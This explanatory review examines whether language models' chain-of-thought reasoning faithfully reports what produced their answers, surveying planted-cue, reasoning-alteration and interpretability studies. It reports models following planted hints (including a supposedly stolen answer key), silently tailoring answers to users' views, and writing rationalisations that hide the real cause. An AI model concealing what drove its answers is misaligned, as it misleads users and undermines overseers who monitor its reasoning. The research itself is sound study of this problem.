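# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning explains a model's answers, and what similar reasoning behind opposite decisions shows

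## What it means for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Such a model often writes out a series of steps before it answers, and this text is its chain of thought. For example, when asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, add the three sides and answer 30 cm. Writing the steps often improves the answer. The steps also read like an account of how the model reached its answer, and many people assume that they are one.

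Researchers disagree about whether to treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless somebody verifies it by other means, and they surveyed 1,000 papers to see how many researchers assume otherwise. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of the case against chains of thought relies on too narrow a test. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what counts as a faithful explanation. Answering that question starts with how a model produces text.

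### Writing one token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the whole sequence so far, computes one more token, appends it and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". Only the sequence itself carries information from one round to the next. (Real systems also keep a cache of intermediate results, but the cache holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board in each interval. That person would write down intermediate results. They would also do some of the work in their head without recording it, and might use abbreviations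 that nobody else could read.

The loop explains why a chain of thought can matter. Within one round, information runs through the model's layers in one direction only, which limits how much work the round can do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the written text. If a task needs enough consecutive steps, the model must therefore pass some of them through the text, but other reasoning that affects the answer may never appear there.

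The loop also explains why a chain of thought need not affect the answer. When the model writes its answer, the prompt is still in the sequence, before the chain. *Position*, an essay on self-consistency (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes the model as drawing a chain c from p(· | prompt) and then an answer a from p(· | prompt, c), so the answer can draw on both. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes by which information can travel from the prompt to the answer, either through the chain or directly. A sum as easy as 5 + 12 + 13 may well fit into a single round of the loop, in which case the model can take the direct route and still write the chain.

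Text that helps produce an answer may still be a poor account of how the model produced it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the sixth number in the Catalan sequence, which turns up in counting problems. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, then arrives at 42. It needs every one of those numbers, but they do not explain the 42 because the list does not include the rule for computing the next number from the earlier ones. A variant of the program could add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. The program would work as well as before, but an outsider would misread every entry in the new list of 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24. The comparison is imperfect because a chain of thought about a triangle does name its rule, the Pythagorean theorem. But that name is also just text, and it does not show whether the model applied the rule.

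### Which text the reader sees

People use "chain of thought" for several kinds of text. In the older arrangement, a user asks the model to think step by step, or shows it worked examples, and the steps appear in the reply. Developers have since trained models to reason before replying to any request, writing thinking tokens in a separate channel. The reply may also contain reasoning, called the stated reasoning. Since the model writes it after the thinking tokens, it may be a retelling of them, accurate or not, so researchers have to test the two texts separately. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, did this with three models whose interfaces returned both.

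The reasoning and the answer may differ because, as Levy and colleagues note, developers train the answer to serve a reader, whereas the reasoning before it is meant to support the answer. If training rewards only the final answer, the model need not write thinking tokens that a person would understand correctly.

Most users cannot check, because they never see the thinking tokens. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary, which the interface for newer Claude models returns only if the developer asks for it. OpenAI's programming interface does not return its models' reasoning tokens either. So the "reasoning" people read from a leading commercial model is usually a summary or the stated reasoning, and a finding about thinking tokens does not automatically apply to either.

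### Faithful, plausible, incomplete

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned.

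Human opinion cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who need the explanation don't already understand the model and can only judge how convincing the explanation looks. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations doesn't settle it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting only the outputs with highlighted words, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system produced its output.

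They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information and will deviate from that computation somewhere. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

Zaman and Srivastava's objection also centres on loss of information. A language model computes in many components at once, while a chain of thought is a single line of prose, so any chain must leave things out. A chain is incomplete if it omits a cause of the answer without misstating the others. It may describe only one of several internal pathways the model followed at once, or only part of a single pathway. Zaman and Srivastava hold that many chains that critics label unfaithful are merely incomplete.

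An incomplete explanation is hard to distinguish from a misleading one when the missing cause decided the answer. Most readers assume that the reasons listed were enough to produce the answer, and if they were not, the omission misleads even though every sentence is true. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction by degree. They describe a chain that leaves out a memorised shortcut as "lossy, not false", and a chain that presents a different decision process from the one the model used as actively misleading.

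The second description fits post-hoc rationalisation, which is reasoning written to support an answer already settled on other grounds. The term can be confusing because a chain of thought appears before the answer on the page. "Post hoc" here refers to the order of causes. If something in the prompt fixes the answer before the model writes its first step, the reasoning comes after the decision.

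### Four requirements and one triangle

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps the causes that matter and relates them correctly. They break this down into four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. One of their examples can illustrate all four. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the prompt includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". This line is a planted cue, a hint that experimenters insert to sway the answer. The model works out the 13 cm hypotenuse correctly, but it copies the false sum into its last step and answers 32 cm without mentioning where the sum came from.

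Causal relevance concerns individual steps. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer the same. For example, suppose we change the line that gives the third side from 13 cm to 14 cm. A model that adds the sides should now answer 31 cm. A model that copies the total from the prompt will answer 32 cm either way, so its step about the third side was irrelevant, though correct. A wrong step can also be irrelevant. Barez and colleagues describe a chain in which the model gives the third side of a triangle as 16 cm and then, without comment, uses the correct 13 cm in the sum.

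Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the reasoning that the model wrote down, not on some other factor. This example fails that requirement because, although the theorem and the square root are correct, the 32 cm comes from the planted line. Zaman and Srivastava offer a way to quantify this by splitting a hint's influence into two parts.

- Direct effect: P(32 | prompt with hint, original chain) − P(32 | prompt without hint, original chain)
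- Indirect effect: P(32 | prompt without hint, hinted chain) − P(32 | prompt without hint, original chain)

Here P(32 | …) is the probability that the model answers 32 cm, the original chain is the one it wrote without the hint, and the hinted chain is the one it wrote with the hint. In practice, one averages over many questions. If the hint's whole influence is direct, the chain carries none of that influence and is purely a post-hoc rationalisation. In the triangle example, however, the last step of the hinted chain contains "= 32 cm", and a model that reads this will very probably repeat it, so the indirect effect should be large. The chain then helps to cause the answer but still misleads the reader about where the answer came from, so evidence that a chain influences the answer is not enough to show that it explains the answer.

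The missing acknowledgement is a failure of completeness, which requires the chain to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. For Barez and colleagues, one more sentence saying that the prompt gives the total as 32 cm and that the model is using that figure would be enough; they do not require a record of every internal operation. Jia and colleagues use "completeness" for a different, more technical property, which holds when I(P; A | C) is close to zero, that is, when the prompt P adds almost no information about the answer A for someone who already has the chain C. A model that writes "= 30 cm" in its chain and then answers 32 cm fails by this measure, because only the prompt accounts for the change. The model that silently copies 32 cm into its chain would pass, since anyone who has read the chain can predict the answer. The measure therefore detects information that bypasses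 the text, but not a text that misrepresents where its information came from.

Soundness means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as correct logic and arithmetic. The chain with the false sum is unsound. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required for a faithful chain, because a model can itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards they call all four properties jointly necessary. The triangle example supports the first statement. If the model had written that it was taking the total of 32 cm from the prompt, its arithmetic would have been just as bad, but its report would have been accurate. Readers need soundness if they want to rely on the answer, but not if they only want to know what produced it.

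### Why no test observes faithfulness directly

Checking any of these requirements except soundness means comparing a text with a computation, and people can read only the text. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can record every step of the computation, but the record is not divided into reasons that they could compare with the sentences of the chain. Instead, they can work out what would follow if the chain were faithful and test whether it does.

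Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that most such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests change an input and compare outputs, which shows only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank add that inspecting those processes would not be enough to determine faithfulness, since nobody has established how far they may differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

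*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing one part of the input shifts the model's output, researchers have learned that its true reasoning process depends on that part in this context. They can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. Both positions seem right, though limited, and together they imply that such a test can show that an explanation omits a cause, but not that the whole explanation is faithful. If removing the false line from the triangle prompt turns 32 cm back into 30 cm, the line was a cause, and a chain that does not mention it is incomplete. Even if the chain mentions the line, its other steps may not have affected the answer.

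Researchers have tested faithfulness in four ways. First, they plant a cue in the prompt and, when the answer moves towards it, check whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, they alter the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with dots, and see whether the answer changes. Third, they inspect the model's internals. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether the chain engages the same internal concepts as the model's direct answer and whether those concepts drive the answer. Fourth, they compare the reasoning that a model writes for different decisions, as Jeripity Venkata does with pairs of responses in which one model answers the same question in opposite ways under two prompts. This comparison assumes that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar,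 which is one of three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found beneath earlier work on faithfulness. If this assumption holds, faithful explanations of opposite decisions should differ.

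## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the reasoning mentions it

In a planted-cue test, experimenters supply one cause of the answer themselves, so they know what to look for in the chain of thought. As Zaman and Srivastava point out, most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful are based on this test.

### The test step by step

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, illustrate the test with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly picks Mississippian. The experimenters then add a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. They set the case aside if the model still picks Mississippian, but if it switches to Hohokam, a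 judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue. One response counts as an acknowledgement because the model favours Mississippian in its reasoning and then defers to the professor, whereas another doesn't count because the model simply asserts that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

Suppose experimenters do this with 1,000 questions (the counts here are invented). The model switches to the cued answer on 200 of them, and its reasoning mentions the professor in 80 of those cases. The acknowledgement rate is 80/200, or 40%. It excludes the 800 questions on which the model did not switch.

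This figure needs two checks. First, models sometimes change their answers because of randomness or small changes in wording, which Chua and Evans found happens about 1% to 5% of the time. If 30 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, and none of those 30 chains mentions the professor, then the cue caused 170 switches, and 80 of those 170 chains acknowledge it, or 47%. Second, a model that comments on everything in the prompt would score 100% even if its comments had no connection with what changed its answers, so experimenters should also check how often the cue comes up when the answer did not switch. Chua and Evans did this, and the models trained to reason at length still scored higher.

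Some papers instead report the share of all questions on which the model followed the cue without mentioning it, which here is 120 of 1,000, or 12%. That figure measures how often hidden influence occurs. The 40% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to believe the explanation of an answer that a cue has swayed.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models including GPT-3.5 difficult reasoning tasks, with biasing cues in the prompt such as a suggested answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the chains of thought rarely mentioned the cues. The 36% measures how much the cues reduced accuracy, not how often the chains of thought omitted them. Developers have long since replaced the models tested.

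Models trained to reason at length acknowledged the cue more often, but still often left it out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. With the professor cue, Chua and Evans found a rate of 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but wasn't trained to reason at length. Their results for other cues varied a lot.

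| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", every model scored near 0%. *Inference-Time-Compute*, an earlier research note from the same project, speculates that training makes some cues more acceptable to mention than others. For example, a professor's opinion may be a more respectable reason to change an answer than a user's doubt. The note also reports that telling the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning had no significant effect on their rates.

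Chua and Evans suspect that the difference between the two groups of models comes from training. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, a program that scores entire responses, reasoning included, by how well people would like them. R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. A reward model's input doesn't show that the answer switched, so it may score a remark about deferring to a professor as a mistake. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of a reward model, it gave higher scores to the chains that left the cue out. They call this evidence indirect because they had no access to the reward models that developers use.

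*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) gives more direct evidence by testing one model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. After training to imitate sample responses, the model followed the cue 19% of the time, and its chain concealed the cue in 43% of those cases. The next stage trained it on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. It then followed the cue 15% of the time, but concealment rose to 57%. Before the training on pairs, the model often worked out the right answer, wrote that the planted one differed, and openly switched to it. Afterwards, it tended to rework the derivation until it reached the planted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced cue-following to 10%, while the concealment rate stayed about the same. The test covered only one model family and 100 questions, but the results fit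 the idea that training on preferences favours chains that look like independent work.

### Thinking tokens and replies in open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Five cues added text to the prompt: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given a certain answer before, an answer key in the question's metadata, a note about which letter an automated grader expects, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access to the key. A sixth cue reordered the options and rarely worked. With the five text cues, models switched to the cued answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.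 Rates were lowest for the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and the professor's opinion (53.9%), and highest for the grader note (77.7%) and the stolen key (79.4%).

These models return their thinking tokens separately from the reply, so Young also searched both for keywords related to the cue. On average, keywords appeared in the thinking tokens in 87.5% of cases and in the reply in 28.6%. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the cue's influence in their thinking tokens and systematically suppress it in the reply.

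A companion paper gives reason to doubt that the gap is mostly suppression. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted 10,506 cases by where the keywords appeared. They appeared in both the thinking tokens and the reply in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking tokens in 55.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Young read about 60 of the cases and found that in the models with the widest gaps, the reply was usually a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B replied this way in 447 of the 452 cases where it followed the grader cue. A single letter satisfies the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer. It conceals the cue, but it also gives no explanation that could be false. The 28.6% figure therefore mixes replies whose stated reasoning leaves out the cue with replies that contain no stated reasoning.

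DeepSeek R1 gave a false explanation for a planted answer to a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients. Its thinking tokens included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option. Its reply supported the planted answer with an argument about diluted urine and mineral deposits that was not in the thinking tokens. Young considers this pattern the most worrying but does not report how common it is.

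The 87.5% also needs some caution, because keyword matching can count chains that never acknowledge the cue. Young calls the method conservative because it misses paraphrases, but the lists include everyday words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". Chains typically run to thousands of tokens, so they can easily contain one of these words in an unrelated sentence.

### Newer models and less obvious cues

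Dhoot and colleagues ran their main experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each model they chose 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer, and planted a wrong answer in a metadata tag. All eleven models chose the planted answer more often than they did without the tag, and much of this went unacknowledged. To measure the effect, the researchers took the share of all questions on which a model followed the cue without mentioning it, and subtracted the share on which it picked the same option with no cue present. In the invented example, that would be roughly 12% minus 3%, or 9 percentage points. The real figures ranged from 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. The raw thinking tokens of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are not available, so the judge presumably read a summary or the stated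 reasoning, and GPT-5.5's high figure may partly reflect what that text left out.

Omissions were much rarer when the cue took some work to decode. Dhoot and colleagues were replicating Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who had found the same in Gemini models. Instead of the letter C, the prompt might give (X + D) mod 4, with letters counted from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is C. For most models, the rate of following these cues without mentioning them fell close to the rate expected with no cue. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them fairly often, but its reasoning almost always disclosed this.

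One explanation is that a model must write down any arithmetic it cannot do within a single round of the loop, and the judge will then find it. This explanation is incomplete, because the models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. Dhoot and colleagues also cannot tell whether a model ignored a hard cue because it failed to decode it or because reasoning about the cue made it less inclined to follow it. Either way, cues that give the answer directly are unusually easy to use without mentioning, and most published rates come from such cues.

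Real prompts contain subtler influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, then asked for their views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The information came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, as when an AI agent looks through somebody's email, and it was either a plain summary or the raw messages. They then checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the user's views. Every model stated this decision less often when the same text came from a tool, and less often for raw messages than for a summary. Tailoring the answer without saying so was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool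 results.

Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common with user messages. Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer was tailored. Given one tailored answer and one that was not, it scored the tailored one higher about 71% to 73% of the time. Letting it read the chain of thought as well improved this by only one or two percentage points for user messages, and by no detectable amount for tool results.

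### What counts as a mention

DeepSeek R1's acknowledgement rate is 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 59% for the professor cue in Chua and Evans's. In Young's data it is 74.8% under one scoring method and 94.8% under another. Cue wording and model version account for some of the spread across studies, but Young's two figures come from identical responses and differ only because of the scoring method.

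Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements of the cue in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the search had not flagged raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The ranking of the twelve models also changed with the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined search and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

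The methods disagreed most about the professor cue, where the combined method found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. Young gives the example of a chain that mentions the professor's suggestion of B and then states that, after careful analysis, the model also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the chain mentions the professor, but Sonnet does not, because the chain attributes the answer to the model's own analysis. Young considers both readings defensible, and both are reasonable definitions of "acknowledge", but the stricter one is a better test of whether the chain correctly reports what caused the answer. The case is in the data only because the model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion, so a chain that presents the agreement as a coincidence is probably wrong about the cause.

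A strict judge can be unreliable too. Young had no human labels to check any of the three methods against. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a smaller open-weight model, against their own annotations. The judge agreed with the annotations in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the chains it marked as acknowledging the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did.

Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. When Gema and colleagues rescored their transcripts with a second judge, they counted more stated decisions in every model, but their main findings about tools and raw material were reproduced. It is therefore safer to claim that one kind of cue goes unmentioned more often than another, in the same model and under the same judge, than to claim that a model is 39% or 75% faithful.

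### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Even a perfect judge could only establish that the chain of thought doesn't mention the cue, and Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a chain may simply be incomplete. They say the test measures whether a model's reasoning mentions a planted cue, which is useful to know but different from whether the explanation matches the model's computation.

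Zaman and Srivastava started by reproducing the usual result. In three small models, the test labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful for every combination of cue and dataset. Many of those chains passed other tests of faithfulness, which alter the reasoning or the model. Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether the model would mention the cue if given more chances. They reasoned that another sample might include the cue if the chain had omitted it because it is a compressed report, but that more samples should not help if the chain is truly unfaithful.

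To measure this they drew 128 responses to each question and computed a score called faithful@k:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that moved to the cued answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k responses, drawn at random from the n, all omit the cue. The score is therefore the probability that at least one of them mentions it, averaged over the questions. With the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square cues, the small models' scores hardly rose. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason, improved on all three cues.

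These figures are easy to misread as acknowledgement rates. Suppose 40 responses to a question move to the cued answer and 4 of them mention the cue. Then faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%, even though 90% of the responses leave the cue out. A user normally reads one response, so faithful@1 is the more relevant figure for them.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the score might just pick out lucky samples, and they offer two replies. First, the score rises steadily with k, which they consider inconsistent with a model that is faithful only at random. But the formula guarantees that the score never falls as k grows, whatever the reason for the mentions. Second, they argue that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every cue, whereas the score rises steeply for the professor cue and stays almost flat for the others. But a difference in base rates would be enough to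 explain this. If a model mentioned a cue in one response out of a thousand, its score at k = 16 would still be only about 1.6%. Faithful@k does show that a model can often mention the professor but doesn't in many of its responses.

Token limits don't convincingly explain the omissions either. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that tight limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but they tested this by sampling more responses, not longer ones. Chen and colleagues found that chains omitting the cue tended to be longer than those mentioning it. In Young's comparison of thinking tokens and replies, the thinking had a median length of 4,348 when neither text mentioned the cue and 4,832 when both did. That difference is small, and mentioning the cue takes only one sentence.

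Their evidence from causal mediation, which separates a cue's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain, is stronger. To measure the indirect effect, they took a chain that the model wrote under the cue's influence but that never mentions the cue, placed it after a prompt without the cue, and checked whether the cued answer became more probable. With the professor cue, it became more probable for all three small models on all three datasets. When the metadata gave the answer outright, most of the effect was direct, while with the black squares more of it went through the chain. So these chains are not purely post-hoc rationalisation.

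They can still mislead, as the copied total did in the triangle example. The sentence associating the Hohokam with temple mounds could well push the model towards Hohokam, but a reader would think the model chose that answer based on knowledge of archaeology.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing mention does not prove the rest of a chain false, and they do not claim that all chains are faithful. But the test counts only cases in which the model's answer changed when the cue was added. Apart from the few answers that would have changed anyway, the reasons in these chains were therefore not enough to produce the answer by themselves. Some of these chains may be what Barez and colleagues call "lossy, not false", and others may be actively misleading. The cue test cannot distinguish them because it checks only whether the cue is mentioned. To find out whether the stated reasons contributed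 to the answer, researchers have to change those reasons and see whether the answer changes.

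## Experiments that alter the reasoning or look inside the model

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised four tests that alter a model's chain of thought (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*). The model they tested is several generations old, but researchers still use versions of all four.

### Four ways to alter a chain

In one question used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must work out what share of the population has at least four. Its original chain multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, which is one of the options. The researchers had a second model rewrite one sentence of the chain so that 24% became 20%, and let the first model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still said 24%, so the model had followed the altered chain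 instead of the prompt.

| Alteration | Result that would count against the chain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same | The missing steps did not affect it |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model may be ignoring what it wrote |
| Replace the chain with dots | Accuracy rises as it does with a real chain | The benefit comes from extra computation that the text does not describe |
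| Reword the chain | Accuracy falls | The wording carries information that a reader cannot see |

Dots did not improve accuracy and rewording barely reduced it, so the benefit of reasoning in this model seemed to come from the chain's content. In the other two tests, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

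A chain of thought can also change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Yet LogiQA ranked second of the eight tasks, after AQuA, in how much the answers depended on the chain.

### What an unchanged answer means

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes using a simpler score, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning.

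Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in other models but doubted the score. A weak model that picks option A whatever the question is will give the same answer with and without a chain. Its reasoning then looks post hoc, although the model merely has a habit of picking A. To allow for this, they divided the score by a measure of the habit:

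normalised score = (share of questions with the same answer with and without a chain) ÷ (share with the same letter after shuffling the options)

The normalised score closely tracked accuracy. R², which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how well a straight line fits the relationship, was 0.74, compared with 0.025 before normalising. Bentham and colleagues think this suggests the score is too crude, and they dispute that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning.

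Part of the correlation is arithmetic. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly both with and without a chain must give the same answer on at least 90% of them. Shuffling the options adds to the effect. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1, while a model that is always right scores about 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, because it keeps the same letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time. The better model therefore counts as less faithful, whatever its chains contain.

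Even on a single question, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may have learned the information in the steps during training (parametric knowledge) and use it without writing it down. If a model silently adds the triangle's sides and then writes out the same sum, deleting the written sum would not change the answer, but the sum would still describe what the model did. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

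After an inserted mistake, the answer may also stay the same because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, therefore checked how the model got back to its answer. They had OpenAI's o3 write flawed arguments for wrong answers to 7,186 problems, placed each argument at the start of a model's thinking tokens and let the model continue. They kept only cases in which the argument opposed the model's own original reasoning. To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

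- Its reasoning and its answer had to support the same conclusion, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model explained why it had changed course.
- The inserted argument had to change the conclusion of either the model's subsequent reasoning or its answer.

Twelve open-weight models failed in 49.7% of cases. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, including silent corrections, in which a model abandoned the flawed argument without identifying the flaw. Inconsistencies without an insertion were comparatively rare, so 49.7% is not an estimate of how often ordinary chains are unfaithful. The second condition is also questionable, because a model that openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer fails for not changing its conclusion. Most readers would say that such a model reasoned well and reported its reasoning honestly.

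Inserted text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Lanham and colleagues found that long strings of dots slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks, perhaps because the model's training data did not include such strings. Han and colleagues had a related problem with commercial models, whose developers prevent outsiders from editing the thinking tokens. They instead supplied the flawed argument earlier in the conversation, but the models often treated it as something the user had written, so their responses gave little evidence of how they use their own reasoning.

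### When the answer settles

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by interrupting the model instead of altering its text. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

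These averages combine very different tasks. If we ignore brief flips, Qwen3-4B kept its first answer in 99% of cases when selecting a software tool, 67% of cases on multiple-choice questions, and only 24% of cases on mathematics problems with numeric answers. So "decide early" describes tool selection well, but not most of the mathematics problems. Datta and colleagues also tested harder benchmarks, where between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. The model may have used some of that text to check its answer, and a check can matter even if it finds nothing wrong.

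A forced answer also shows only which option is ahead, not by how much. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step, mostly on tasks where reasoning adds little accuracy, such as commonsense questions. Ordinary chat models ended with a different answer from their initial one in 25% of cases, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%, and models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output in 65%. In this last group, the probability often rose sharply near the end of the chain, which suggests that these models needed the whole chain. In QwQ-32B, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the probability shifted noticeably during the chain even when the answer stayed the same.

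Lewis-Lim and colleagues then planted cues. In two of the imitators, chains that never mentioned the cue still often guided the model towards the cued answer, which agrees with Zaman and Srivastava's mediation results. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the cued answer was already probable before the chain began and stayed probable even when the chain acknowledged the cue. The imitators' chains that omitted the cue would therefore score higher on a test of influence than the other models' chains that acknowledged it.

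Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured the influence of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. Altering one step is not enough, because another step may support the same answer. They therefore alter the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, and average the two effects:

score(s) = ½ |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + ½ |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)|

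Here a is the answer, s is the step, C is everything before the step, and a prime marks an altered version. Suppose s double-checks a result the model has already derived (these numbers are invented). With the earlier steps intact, the probability of the answer is 0.9 whether or not the check is altered, so the first difference is 0. With the earlier steps altered, the probability is 0.9 with a correct check and 0.2 with an altered one, so the second difference is 0.7. The score is 0.35, whereas the usual test would have scored the check 0.

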